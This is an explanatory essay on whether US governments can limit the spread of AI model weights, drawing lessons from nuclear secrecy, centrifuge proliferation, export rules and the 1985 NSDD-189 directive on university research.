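# Can governments control the spread of AI model weights? Lessons from US controls on sensitive research

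## What are model weights, and what tools does a government have to stop knowledge from spreading?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The strongest models can now find security flaws in software and help with laboratory biology, so governments have begun to ask whether these files should be shared as freely as other software. The United States has faced a similar question about other knowledge since 1940, when American physicists began to withhold papers on uranium from publication. Its officials have since tried secrecy, export licences, conditions on research funding, appeals to scientists' judgement, and controls on the equipment needed to put the knowledge to use.

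### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on its input. Engineers first choose the operations and how they fit together, a design called the architecture. At that stage the program produces nonsense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the export office of the US Commerce Department, describes how engineers then feed the program large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm checks the outputs and adjusts the weights. The weights make the results of some operations count for more than others.

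Suppose a program estimates the price of a flat as *a* times the floor area plus *b* times the number of rooms. The formula is the architecture, *a* and *b* are the weights, and training is the search for values of *a* and *b* that fit past sales. A large language model may have a trillion weights instead of two. Rivals can often read about an architecture or reverse-engineer it, which may be far easier than training new weights, so most of what a developer has paid for is in the file of weights.

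After training a model, the developer can let other people use it without giving them the weights. Such a hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then inspect and adapt the model, and a firm can run it without sending its data to anyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many developers who publish their weights keep back the training data or the full code. The weights alone are enough to run the model or change it.

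Someone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data, can undo that work at little cost. If the developer later deletes the original file, the downloaded copies remain, and their holders can pass them on. Licence terms give the developer much weaker control than keeping the weights private. Özcan and colleagues report that users allegedly put Meta's open-weight models to Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

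A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a file of about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second can transfer that file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Faegre Drinker's law firm summary *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the 2025 rule's threshold for controlled models as 10²⁶ training operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of that size needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have to run day and night for roughly 290 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing needed to produce the weights would cost about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

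Faster chips or a bigger cluster would shorten the training run, and compressing the file would shorten the transfer, but training would still take far longer than copying. Someone with a copy still needs hardware to run the model. A terabyte is more than one AI chip can hold in memory, so the model needs a server with several chips, or a few servers. A medium-sized company could afford to buy that hardware, and many criminals could rent it.

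### Five tools, and the people they bind

Classification is a formal government decision to keep information secret and limit access to people the government has cleared. It binds officials, soldiers and contractors. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so a chemist with no clearance and no government contract is outside the system. Nuclear weapons information is an exception because a statute makes it secret no matter who produces it. The government can also place private inventors under invention secrecy orders, which prevent their patent applications from being published.

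Export licensing covers much more private activity. Anyone who wants to send a controlled item abroad must first get permission, whether they are a company, a university or an individual, and regardless of who paid for the work. American rules apply to items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere in the world and some foreign products made with American technology. They give the government little power over a foreigner who has worked out the same thing independently.

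Conditions on funding bind only the people who take the money, so a scientist can avoid them by finding other funding. A government agency can require, as a condition of a grant, that it review papers before publication and be allowed to block them, or that no foreign citizens join the project. Voluntary restraint binds still fewer people. Authors, editors or companies agree, among themselves or at an official's request, to withhold something, and any of them can change their mind.

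The remaining tool restricts suppliers of the materials and equipment that people need to use knowledge, such as uranium, laboratory machines or advanced chips, but doesn't restrict the knowledge itself. In October 2022, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced computing chips bound for China, and for certain machines that make them. These are legally ordinary export licences, but they differ in practice from a licence on information because a chip is in one place at a time and a seller who ships it no longer has it. Chips can still be smuggled, and the bureau cited reports of Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, but smuggling a chip provides only that chip, while a smuggled file can be copied any number of times.

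### What counts as an export

The US restricts the spread of knowledge mainly through two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms and military services. The ITAR also cover "technical data", which *Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, defines as including information required for the design, development, production or manufacture of arms. A provision in the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* excludes information in the public domain from the ITAR controls.

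The EAR definitions, currently set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, matter more for AI. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so an email counts. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The release can happen in a conversation or by letting the person see equipment that reveals the technology. Citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign.

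The EAR and the ITAR treat nationality differently, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff. If an engineer held Iranian citizenship before becoming Canadian, a release to that engineer is an export to Canada under the EAR, which counts only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, but an export to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

Whether weights count as "technology" or "software" matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, in any form, including formulae and models. The 2025 rule, since withdrawn, created an entry for model weights with the letter E, which marks technology.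 Under that classification, a company could need a licence to let its own foreign employee handle the file in California.

Technology or software that a company sends abroad does not count as exported if it is unclassified, it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard, and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Handing over the password can require the same authorisation as handing over the contents.

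### What export law leaves alone

Two exclusions keep most science outside the EAR. The published exclusion covers unclassified technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. It also covers a manuscript submitted to a journal, if the author intends the contents to become public on acceptance.

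The 2025 rule did not control published open-weight models because, as the National Law Review explained, published technology is not subject to the EAR at all. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, also includes an express exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send model weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world. The exclusion for published technology is a policy choice, and Commerce has already made exceptions to it. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to drive a machine that makes a firearm or its frame.

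The fundamental research exclusion protects technology and software before publication if they arise during, or result from, fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) links the term to NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible.

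Laboratories can lose the exclusion under the last part of the definition. If a grant lets the government withhold permission to publish, the exclusion doesn't cover the results until the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in the contract that the government may classify material does not have that effect. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology that a laboratory brings in to do its research. A company that decides to keep its results proprietary makes them subject to the EAR, if they are otherwise within its scope. Export law can therefore reach AI developers that keep their weights secret, but mostly not those that release them freely.

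### Five routes to a new holder

A capability can reach new hands by several routes, and few of the tools bear on more than one or two of them.

| Route | What happens | Tools that can bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | Classification, funding conditions, voluntary restraint |
| Authorised transfer | The developer sends the weights to a partner or a data centre abroad, or gives a foreign employee access | Export licensing |
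| Theft or leak | An intruder or an insider copies the file | Security duties that come with classification or with a licence |
| Distillation | Someone trains another model on the answers of the first, so that it acquires some of the same abilities | The provider's own limits on access; chip controls in part |
| Independent development | Another team trains a comparable model from its own data and code | Control of chips and other equipment |

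Publication, transfer and theft all move a finished file, so the relevant figure is the 2.2 hours. Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere "instantaneously". That is a slight exaggeration for a file of this size, and defenders can use the delay. A licence requirement cannot bind a thief, but it can require the custodian to make theft slow. Under the security conditions that AGORA reproduces, approved data centres had to cap the rate at which information could leave through any interface to the weights. If the weights could leak out through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a well-defined set of functions. For a terabyte, six months works out at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is very slow for any modern network.

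Distillation and independent development both produce a new file, and both require chips and skilled people. The cost may be well below that of the original training run, particularly for someone who can learn from a finished model's answers, which are available to anyone with an account with the provider. The 2025 rule placed no new restriction on such access. An American secrecy order or funding condition has no direct force against a foreign team that trains its own model from scratch, which leaves only control over the equipment.

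So the record since 1940 can show which tool closed which route, for whom and for how long, which is more useful than asking whether secrecy "worked". A rule that delays a foreign company by two years may delay a government with its own laboratories by only a few weeks. A secret that a rival state uncovers within months may still be out of reach of a small group with no physicists.

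## What did nuclear secrecy delay, and what did it fail to stop?

Physicists began to restrict nuclear research before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared from early 1939 that the newly discovered fission of uranium could lead to a bomb, and asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on it. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), several American groups and some leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would honour such a pact, feared losing research money if a rival published first, and thought that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway. After they published, the Americans saw little point in holding back.

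By 1940 Europe was at war and physicists were more receptive to calls for secrecy. Szilard withheld a paper in February, and by the summer American physicists were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly. By then much of the basic science was in print, including the fact that each fission releases two or three neutrons and that uranium-235 is the isotope that matters. Weart lists three findings from the spring of 1940 that stayed unpublished: carbon could serve in a reactor, a reactor could make plutonium, and it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The last two led to the Nagasaki and Hiroshima bombs, respectively.

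The halt in publication itself gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

### The graphite measurement

Of the three findings, the one about carbon is the usual example of a secret that changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was scarce. Physicists express how readily a material absorbs neutrons as a cross-section, measured here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low one. At Columbia University in April 1940, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi measured a promising 3.0 millibarns for carbon. George Pegram, who oversaw their group, thought they should not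 publish the result.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and got about 7.5. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable. The German project came to depend on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply, according to *Piles of piles* (2020).

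The standard account blames an error in the German physicist Bothe's measurement, which the American figure might have exposed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of AI regulation, quotes a version of this account from Arvin Quist's history of classification. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought instead that Bothe had measured correctly, but that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect.

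Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime results with modern values and got a figure close to Peierls's. Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross section of about 3.2 millibarns. The figure for Bothe's graphite, made by Siemens, was about 7.7, largely because it contained about seven boron atoms per million. Both sides had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was probably a lucky error, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

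The Germans found the boron impurity themselves. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, reported it in April 1941. The German army's reviewers acknowledged his finding in February 1942 but concluded that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had ended in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and steelmakers needed the other available coke. American physicists struggled with the same impurity until 1942, when they overcame it with an exceptionally clean coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, hotter furnaces and the highest priority rating in the war economy.

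Given these dates, secrecy could have hidden the diagnosis from the Germans for about a year, but the remedy also depended on having the right coke. Publication might still have made some difference, because a firm figure in the spring of 1940 could have prompted a search for cleaner carbon while Germany still expected a short war. A Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a little purer graphite in 1940. That would not have been enough, since the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first large experiment. The claim that one unpublished number kept Germany from a reactor looks weak. It spread largely because Heisenberg repeatedly blamed Bothe after the war, and the historian Mark Walker has warned against taking that account at face value.

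### Restricted Data

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with legal restrictions, over the objections of many scientists who had built the bomb. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Szilard and the chemist James Franck had also told policymakers that the ideas would spread regardless and that international control should focus on fissionable material, according to the CERN Courier.

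The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled both the ideas and the material, but only within the United States. It gave ownership of the country's fissionable material to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making and using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the government has chosen to release.

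Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding to classify it. On this view, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books, without a government contract, has created a secret that the law forbids them to share. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed more sharing with allies, but kept the Restricted Data category. The government relied on that category in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

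Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the bomb for long. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on what he learned at Los Alamos. The 1946 Act cut Britain off from a project it had helped to create, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Both were large industrial states with first-rate physicists. It was still unclear how much secrecy held back a country with less industry and fewer good physicists, and in 1964 an American weapons laboratory set out to test this.

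### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory was Livermore, in California, and the test took its name from the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified files, has reconstructed the test from heavily censored reports. Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

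The three men had to design a nuclear weapon with a militarily significant yield, using only open literature. They could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. The committee that supervised them accepted questions only in writing, so that its members' reactions would not give anything away. The rules barred the men from looking at anything classified, but they still held the clearances that weapons work requires, because whatever they worked out would be Restricted Data.

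Livermore had planned for the experiment to last one year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and submitted the design to a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer who helped to run the experiment, later told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

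By the mid-1960s, secrecy no longer kept able physicists from a credible first design. The experiment cannot show that they could have made a working bomb, because nobody built the device and the rules excluded engineering and fabrication problems, where skills learned by practice matter most. Frank also put the participants in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have done as well. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of post-war publications to draw on. Even so, they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

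An appendix to their report estimated the cost of producing the plutonium, which the experiment had left out. A plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A government building such a plant could have its physicists design the weapon at the same time. Three years of design work might then not have delayed the first bomb, in which case keeping the design secret would have gained no time against a state that still had to make its own material. Secrecy would have mattered more against a group that had stolen or bought the material and wanted to use it quickly.

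### How the centrifuge spread

A nuclear bomb can be made from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The heavier isotope gathers towards the wall, so the rarer, lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off, and repeating this over many stages makes it gradually purer. The wartime Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down, but German and Austrian prisoners working with Soviet scientists had a reliable version by 1953.

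After the Soviet Union sent the prisoners home in 1956, they took the main ideas behind the Soviet centrifuge to West Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the physicist R. Scott Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The AEC paid one of them, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. It regarded its own centrifuge research as secret, but it released Zippe's reports to the public between 1958 and 1960 because it doubted the Soviet design's potential and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's reports.

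Officials had second thoughts almost at once. In December 1959 the AEC's classification director wrote in a memo, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, that the design had to be kept secret because it could give an unfriendly nation an important part of a weapons programme while using little electricity. Two months later, AEC staff told other agencies that the technology was within reach of 20 countries. The contractor Union Carbide estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to produce weapon-grade uranium, and a non-industrial one about eight years with outside help.

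In July 1960 American officials toured Bonn, The Hague and London to ask for secrecy about gas centrifuges. For the Dutch this reversed the roles of 1946, when they had been asking Washington for classified nuclear information, as the historian Machiel Kleemans notes. Burr (2015) traces the talks through the archives in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. By early 1961 the four governments had an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" to classify further work. Few of those involved expected much from it. The British pointed out that enough had already been published for someone to build inefficient centrifuges. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, told Congress that the secret might be impossible to control but that it was "worth trying". Within weeks of the 1960 tour a trade newsletter had reported the confidential talks, and that October the *New York Times* reported the prospect of a cheaper bomb on its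 front page.

Within the United States, fewer people had access to centrifuge technology than to other nuclear secrets. By the end of 1966, no more than 600 Americans had held a clearance for it, compared with about 20,000 for the older method of enrichment and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. Abroad, nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes within a decade of the agreement, by Kemp's count, and nearly all the new programmes started from Zippe's published reports.

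The best-known theft came in 1975, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took home copies of centrifuge designs and information about suppliers from the Netherlands. He had been working there for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Pakistan could not enrich uranium with drawings alone, so Khan's organisation also bought equipment with civilian uses through covert networks in Europe. From 1987 it supplied Iran with designs and components, and it later sold to Libya as well. Iraq turned down an offer because it feared a sting operation, and got help from German engineers instead.

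Analysts disagree about how much Khan's theft mattered. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* attributes the programmes of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea to illicit procurement and holds that these states could not have made centrifuges by themselves. Kemp thinks Khan's role has been exaggerated. In his chapter for Sokolski's volume, he counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges and finds that 14 reached a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. Teams of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in a year or two. Khan's drawings described a difficult machine and left out key manufacturing specifications, so Kemp believes they probably slowed Pakistan down.

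Kemp's count covers only countries that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and failed or never began. Many of the countries that succeeded on their own, such as France, Japan and Sweden, were also far more industrialised than Khan's customers. But a programme's decision to buy parts abroad shows only that buying looked easier, not that it couldn't have made them. Either way, a country with a stolen centrifuge blueprint still faced years of factory work. Stolen model weights, by contrast, have no missing specifications, and a thief with suitable servers can run them the same week.

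### Controlling the material

Governments never relied on secrecy alone. Producing the fissile material is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Several controls apply directly to that step.

One control is an agreement among suppliers about what they will sell. The United States had tried to restrict sales alone in 1954, when it had the occupation authorities in West Germany veto the sale of three centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation had ended, and by 1960 American officials considered the machines slightly obsolete. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules. Since 2004 a UN resolution has required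 every member state to have export controls on nuclear technology.

The United States also encouraged types of reactor that are poorly suited to making weapon-grade plutonium, and gave up extracting plutonium from its own civilian fuel. This made it harder to build a bomb with plutonium, but the reactors it encouraged run on enriched uranium, which for years only the major nuclear powers could sell. When the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium in 1973, customers saw how dependent they were. Centrifuges offered them a way to enrich uranium themselves, with a respectable civilian purpose.

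The remaining control is inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks declared plants so that other governments learn of any diversion in time to react. These safeguards cannot physically prevent a weapons programme. They work well for reactors, which are large and hot. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant kitchen, while older enrichment plants used 10,000. Its operators can hide it in an ordinary industrial building, or convert a declared plant to weapons use within days. Wood and colleagues conclude that safeguards designed to give timely warning are largely ineffective against such a conversion.

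### Did secrecy or scarcity buy the time?

The best evidence that secrecy worked comes from the centrifuge, because its design was tightly controlled for a time and then published. The Soviet design worked in 1953, and no other country had it until the captured scientists who had worked on it went home. New programmes multiplied after the AEC released Zippe's reports. If the AEC had classified those reports from the start, teams in Israel, Australia or India would have had to rediscover what had taken the Soviet team years to find. Secrecy may also have helped to keep weapons from terrorists. Mark and Scher observe that nine states have nuclear weapons, while there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one.

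That low number alone is weak evidence that secrecy worked, since the same groups have also lacked fissile material. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Far fewer appeared, but many countries that could have built weapons chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for instance, developed centrifuges and went no further. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*, Kemp attributes this restraint to countries' economic and security ties and to the stigma attached to the bomb.

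The evidence that scarce materials caused delay is more direct. Germany identified what was wrong with its graphite but still could not make better graphite. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a bomb design but no plutonium. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and plants before they could test a bomb. In each case, they had or could get the knowledge, but when they could build a bomb depended on when they could get the material.

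Centrifuge technology did not stay scarce either. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any part that export controls could stop. He dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary machine tools caught up with what had been the state of the art. He recommends addressing why states want nuclear weapons. But he would keep some controls, Nextgov reported in *Expert* (2014), because they still hinder the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and make things harder for badly organised programmes such as Libya's. If Kemp's dates are right, the technical barrier held for roughly 20 to 35 years after the first working machine, and longest against the countries with the least industry.

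Model weights resemble both enriched uranium and bomb designs. Like enriched uranium, they are expensive and take a large facility to produce, but whoever holds them can copy them as easily as a bomb design, so inspectors could not account for them by weighing a stockpile.

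## How did NSDD-189 come about, and what does it protect?

Congress had made nuclear weapons information secret by statute, but no comparable law covered university research on computer chips, lasers or robots. In the late 1970s, American officials began to worry that the Soviet Union was collecting this research from campuses and conferences. For several years they tried to prevent this with export rules, visa refusals and requests that scientists censor themselves. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 settled much of the resulting dispute in September 1985, mostly in the universities' favor.

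### From factories to conference halls

In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus more on the know-how to design and manufacture advanced products and less on the products themselves. According to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982), Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which called for a list of militarily critical technologies. The Defense Department produced a classified document of many hundreds of pages.

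People carry know-how in their heads, so controls on it soon covered scientific meetings. The arms export rules already treated a disclosure to foreigners at an American symposium as an export. In February 1980, shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, officials told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage. The same month, the State Department said it would deny visas to eight Soviet scientists who wanted to attend a fusion conference.

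In December 1980 the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast chips suggested that export rules might cover the unclassified results of research it funded, and that only American citizens and immigrants should have access to its projects. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested in a 1981 letter to the secretaries of Defense, State and Commerce, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Corson Report and NSDD 189*. They wrote that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify the whole programme, and that this would be self-defeating because "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle". They added that most of their scientists would change fields rather than accept such constraints.

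A Pentagon task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense, later proposed a graduated system for the same programme. It would have left basic research unrestricted, applied the Commerce Department's rules to commercially valuable research and the State Department's to militarily sensitive dual-use research, and classified purely military technology.

In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers should be more willing to submit their results for government review before publication. The National Security Agency had recently set up a voluntary scheme of this kind for cryptographers. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, was blunter in a speech that the National Academies later quoted. He compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said the weaknesses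 it exploited included academics' dislike of regulation.

Enforcement was sometimes clumsy. In April 1982 customs officers confiscated a computer tape of the Science Citation Index, a guide to published papers, on its way to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. They objected to the tape's technology, not the information on it. The largest intervention came that August, at a meeting of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) in San Diego. With less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department told many researchers that they could not present their unclassified papers because Soviet scientists and other foreigners would attend. Organisers and authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

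### What the Corson panel found

A panel of the National Academies was finishing a study of the problem when the San Diego meeting took place. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired the panel. Its 19 members included Perry and a former director of the National Security Agency, and the Defense Department was one of its sponsors. The members had security clearances and received three secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, and six of them attended two more at a higher level. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), that September.

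The panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But among the serious cases it examined closely, it saw no documented example of a loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It concluded that universities and open communication accounted for very little of the problem. Legal purchases of equipment, espionage, smuggling and resale through other countries had all done more harm. The panel added that the lack of evidence did not mean the Soviets were uninterested, and that open science had surely strengthened the Soviet Union's general scientific base.

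The panel also explained the pattern. Published results in basic science rarely have a direct military use. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and Soviet secrecy made it hard for scientists who read Western journals to pass on what they learned. For this last point, the panel drew on *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982), a RAND study it had commissioned. The knowledge a rival could use quickly was the manufacturing "recipe", the practical steps that turn a principle into a product. People can seldom convey a recipe in writing or in a short conversation, and a visitor has to work alongside a research team for a long time to learn it. The panel therefore worried more about foreign scientists who spent months on a sensitive project than about those who heard a lecture.

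That reasoning applies well to a paper about an AI model, because another team would still have to make the methods it describes work. It applies less well to the model's weights, because using them doesn't require an apprenticeship.

### Security by accomplishment

The panel also argued that openness helps a country stay ahead. Scientists work faster when they can build on each other's latest results, and outside critics catch errors that a closed group would miss. Controls aimed at foreigners would also slow this exchange at home and drive good researchers and students out of the affected fields. American industry was better than Soviet industry at turning new science into products, so if both countries read the same paper, the United States would usually gain more from it. The panel called this strategy "security by accomplishment", as opposed to security by secrecy. Its main example was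 the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s, which had stimulated the electronics and computer industries and given the United States a large lead.

The panel doubted that secrecy could last. Other countries could supply much of the same technology, and once one government had shown that something was feasible, others could confidently start their own programmes.

Security by accomplishment depends on the rival being slower to apply what it learns. It also assumes a contest between states, in which a lead is worth having even if the other side keeps improving. A lead protects much less against a small group that wants to cause harm once and doesn't need to catch up with anyone. The panel focused on the Soviet Union but warned that transfers to other countries might eventually become the larger problem.

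It did not favour complete openness. Some research should be classified, and between that and the great majority of university work it saw a narrow grey area, with parts of microelectronics as the clearest example. Research fell into the grey area only if it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
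- It had identifiable direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies failed the test because the panel saw no significant military use for it, and aerodynamics failed because the field was mature and changed slowly. The last condition is the hardest to meet. It would allow restrictions on an AI model only while nobody outside the United States and its equally careful allies could supply a comparable one.

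Even in the grey area, the panel wanted only mild restrictions, which researchers would accept in advance in their contracts. An agency could bar citizens of named countries from working on a project, but not from the building or ordinary classes. It could also have 60 days to comment on a manuscript and request changes, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel said the government should not use the EAR or the ITAR to impose such restrictions on university research it funded. It also wanted the government to record each restriction so that people could check how often agencies imposed them.

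### How the Soviet Union acquired Western technology

The government published its own account in April 1982, in a CIA report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). Without giving a percentage, the report attributed the "overwhelming majority" of militarily significant acquisitions to the Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners. *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a CIA paper written two months earlier, attributed an "overwhelming share", also without a percentage, to clandestine acquisition and illegal trade, and the rest to legal trade and open sources.

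The CIA still considered academic exchanges a risk. It reported that in each of the previous two years, more than a third of about 50 research proposals under one exchange programme had been completely unacceptable because of the technology that might be lost. That figure shows how often American officials were alarmed by what Soviet visitors asked to study, but not how much technology was lost through the programme.

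*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, gave better figures. Much of it was based on Soviet documents that a KGB officer, codenamed Farewell, had given to the West in 1981. These described a central list of requests from the Soviet arms ministries for Western hardware and documents. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 of these requests. The intelligence services and their East European partners met 60 to 70 percent of them, including about 90 percent of those the Soviets judged most significant, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the total. The most significant group therefore contained roughly 175 to 350 requests, and all other collectors together met only about 18 to 35 of them in five years.

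The figures are sorted by who collected an item, not where it came from. Intelligence officers also gathered material openly, and the white paper credits military intelligence with obtaining the documents of an international radar conference. The 90 percent therefore wasn't all spying, and more than the remaining 10 percent could have come from universities. A National Academies panel complained about this ambiguity in 1987, in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, and asked the intelligence agencies to distinguish more clearly between espionage, diverted shipments and open acquisition. It also warned that Soviet officials might have inflated their successes to impress their superiors.

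Other parts of the white paper support the Corson panel more directly. Most Soviet requests for technology appeared to be for hardware alone. The Soviets struggled to design, test and integrate advanced systems and to produce them in quantity. They were not weak in basic research or applied science, so more journal articles would have helped them little. The 1987 panel judged that espionage was the most significant channel for losses and that export controls did not defend effectively against it. It estimated that, even after all this collecting, the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology.

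The controls in place had mixed results. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired were under Western export controls. But Soviet collectors met only about a third of their requests each year, which the white paper cited as a sign that controls and counterintelligence had some effect. Some requests may have failed for other reasons.

### The text of the directive

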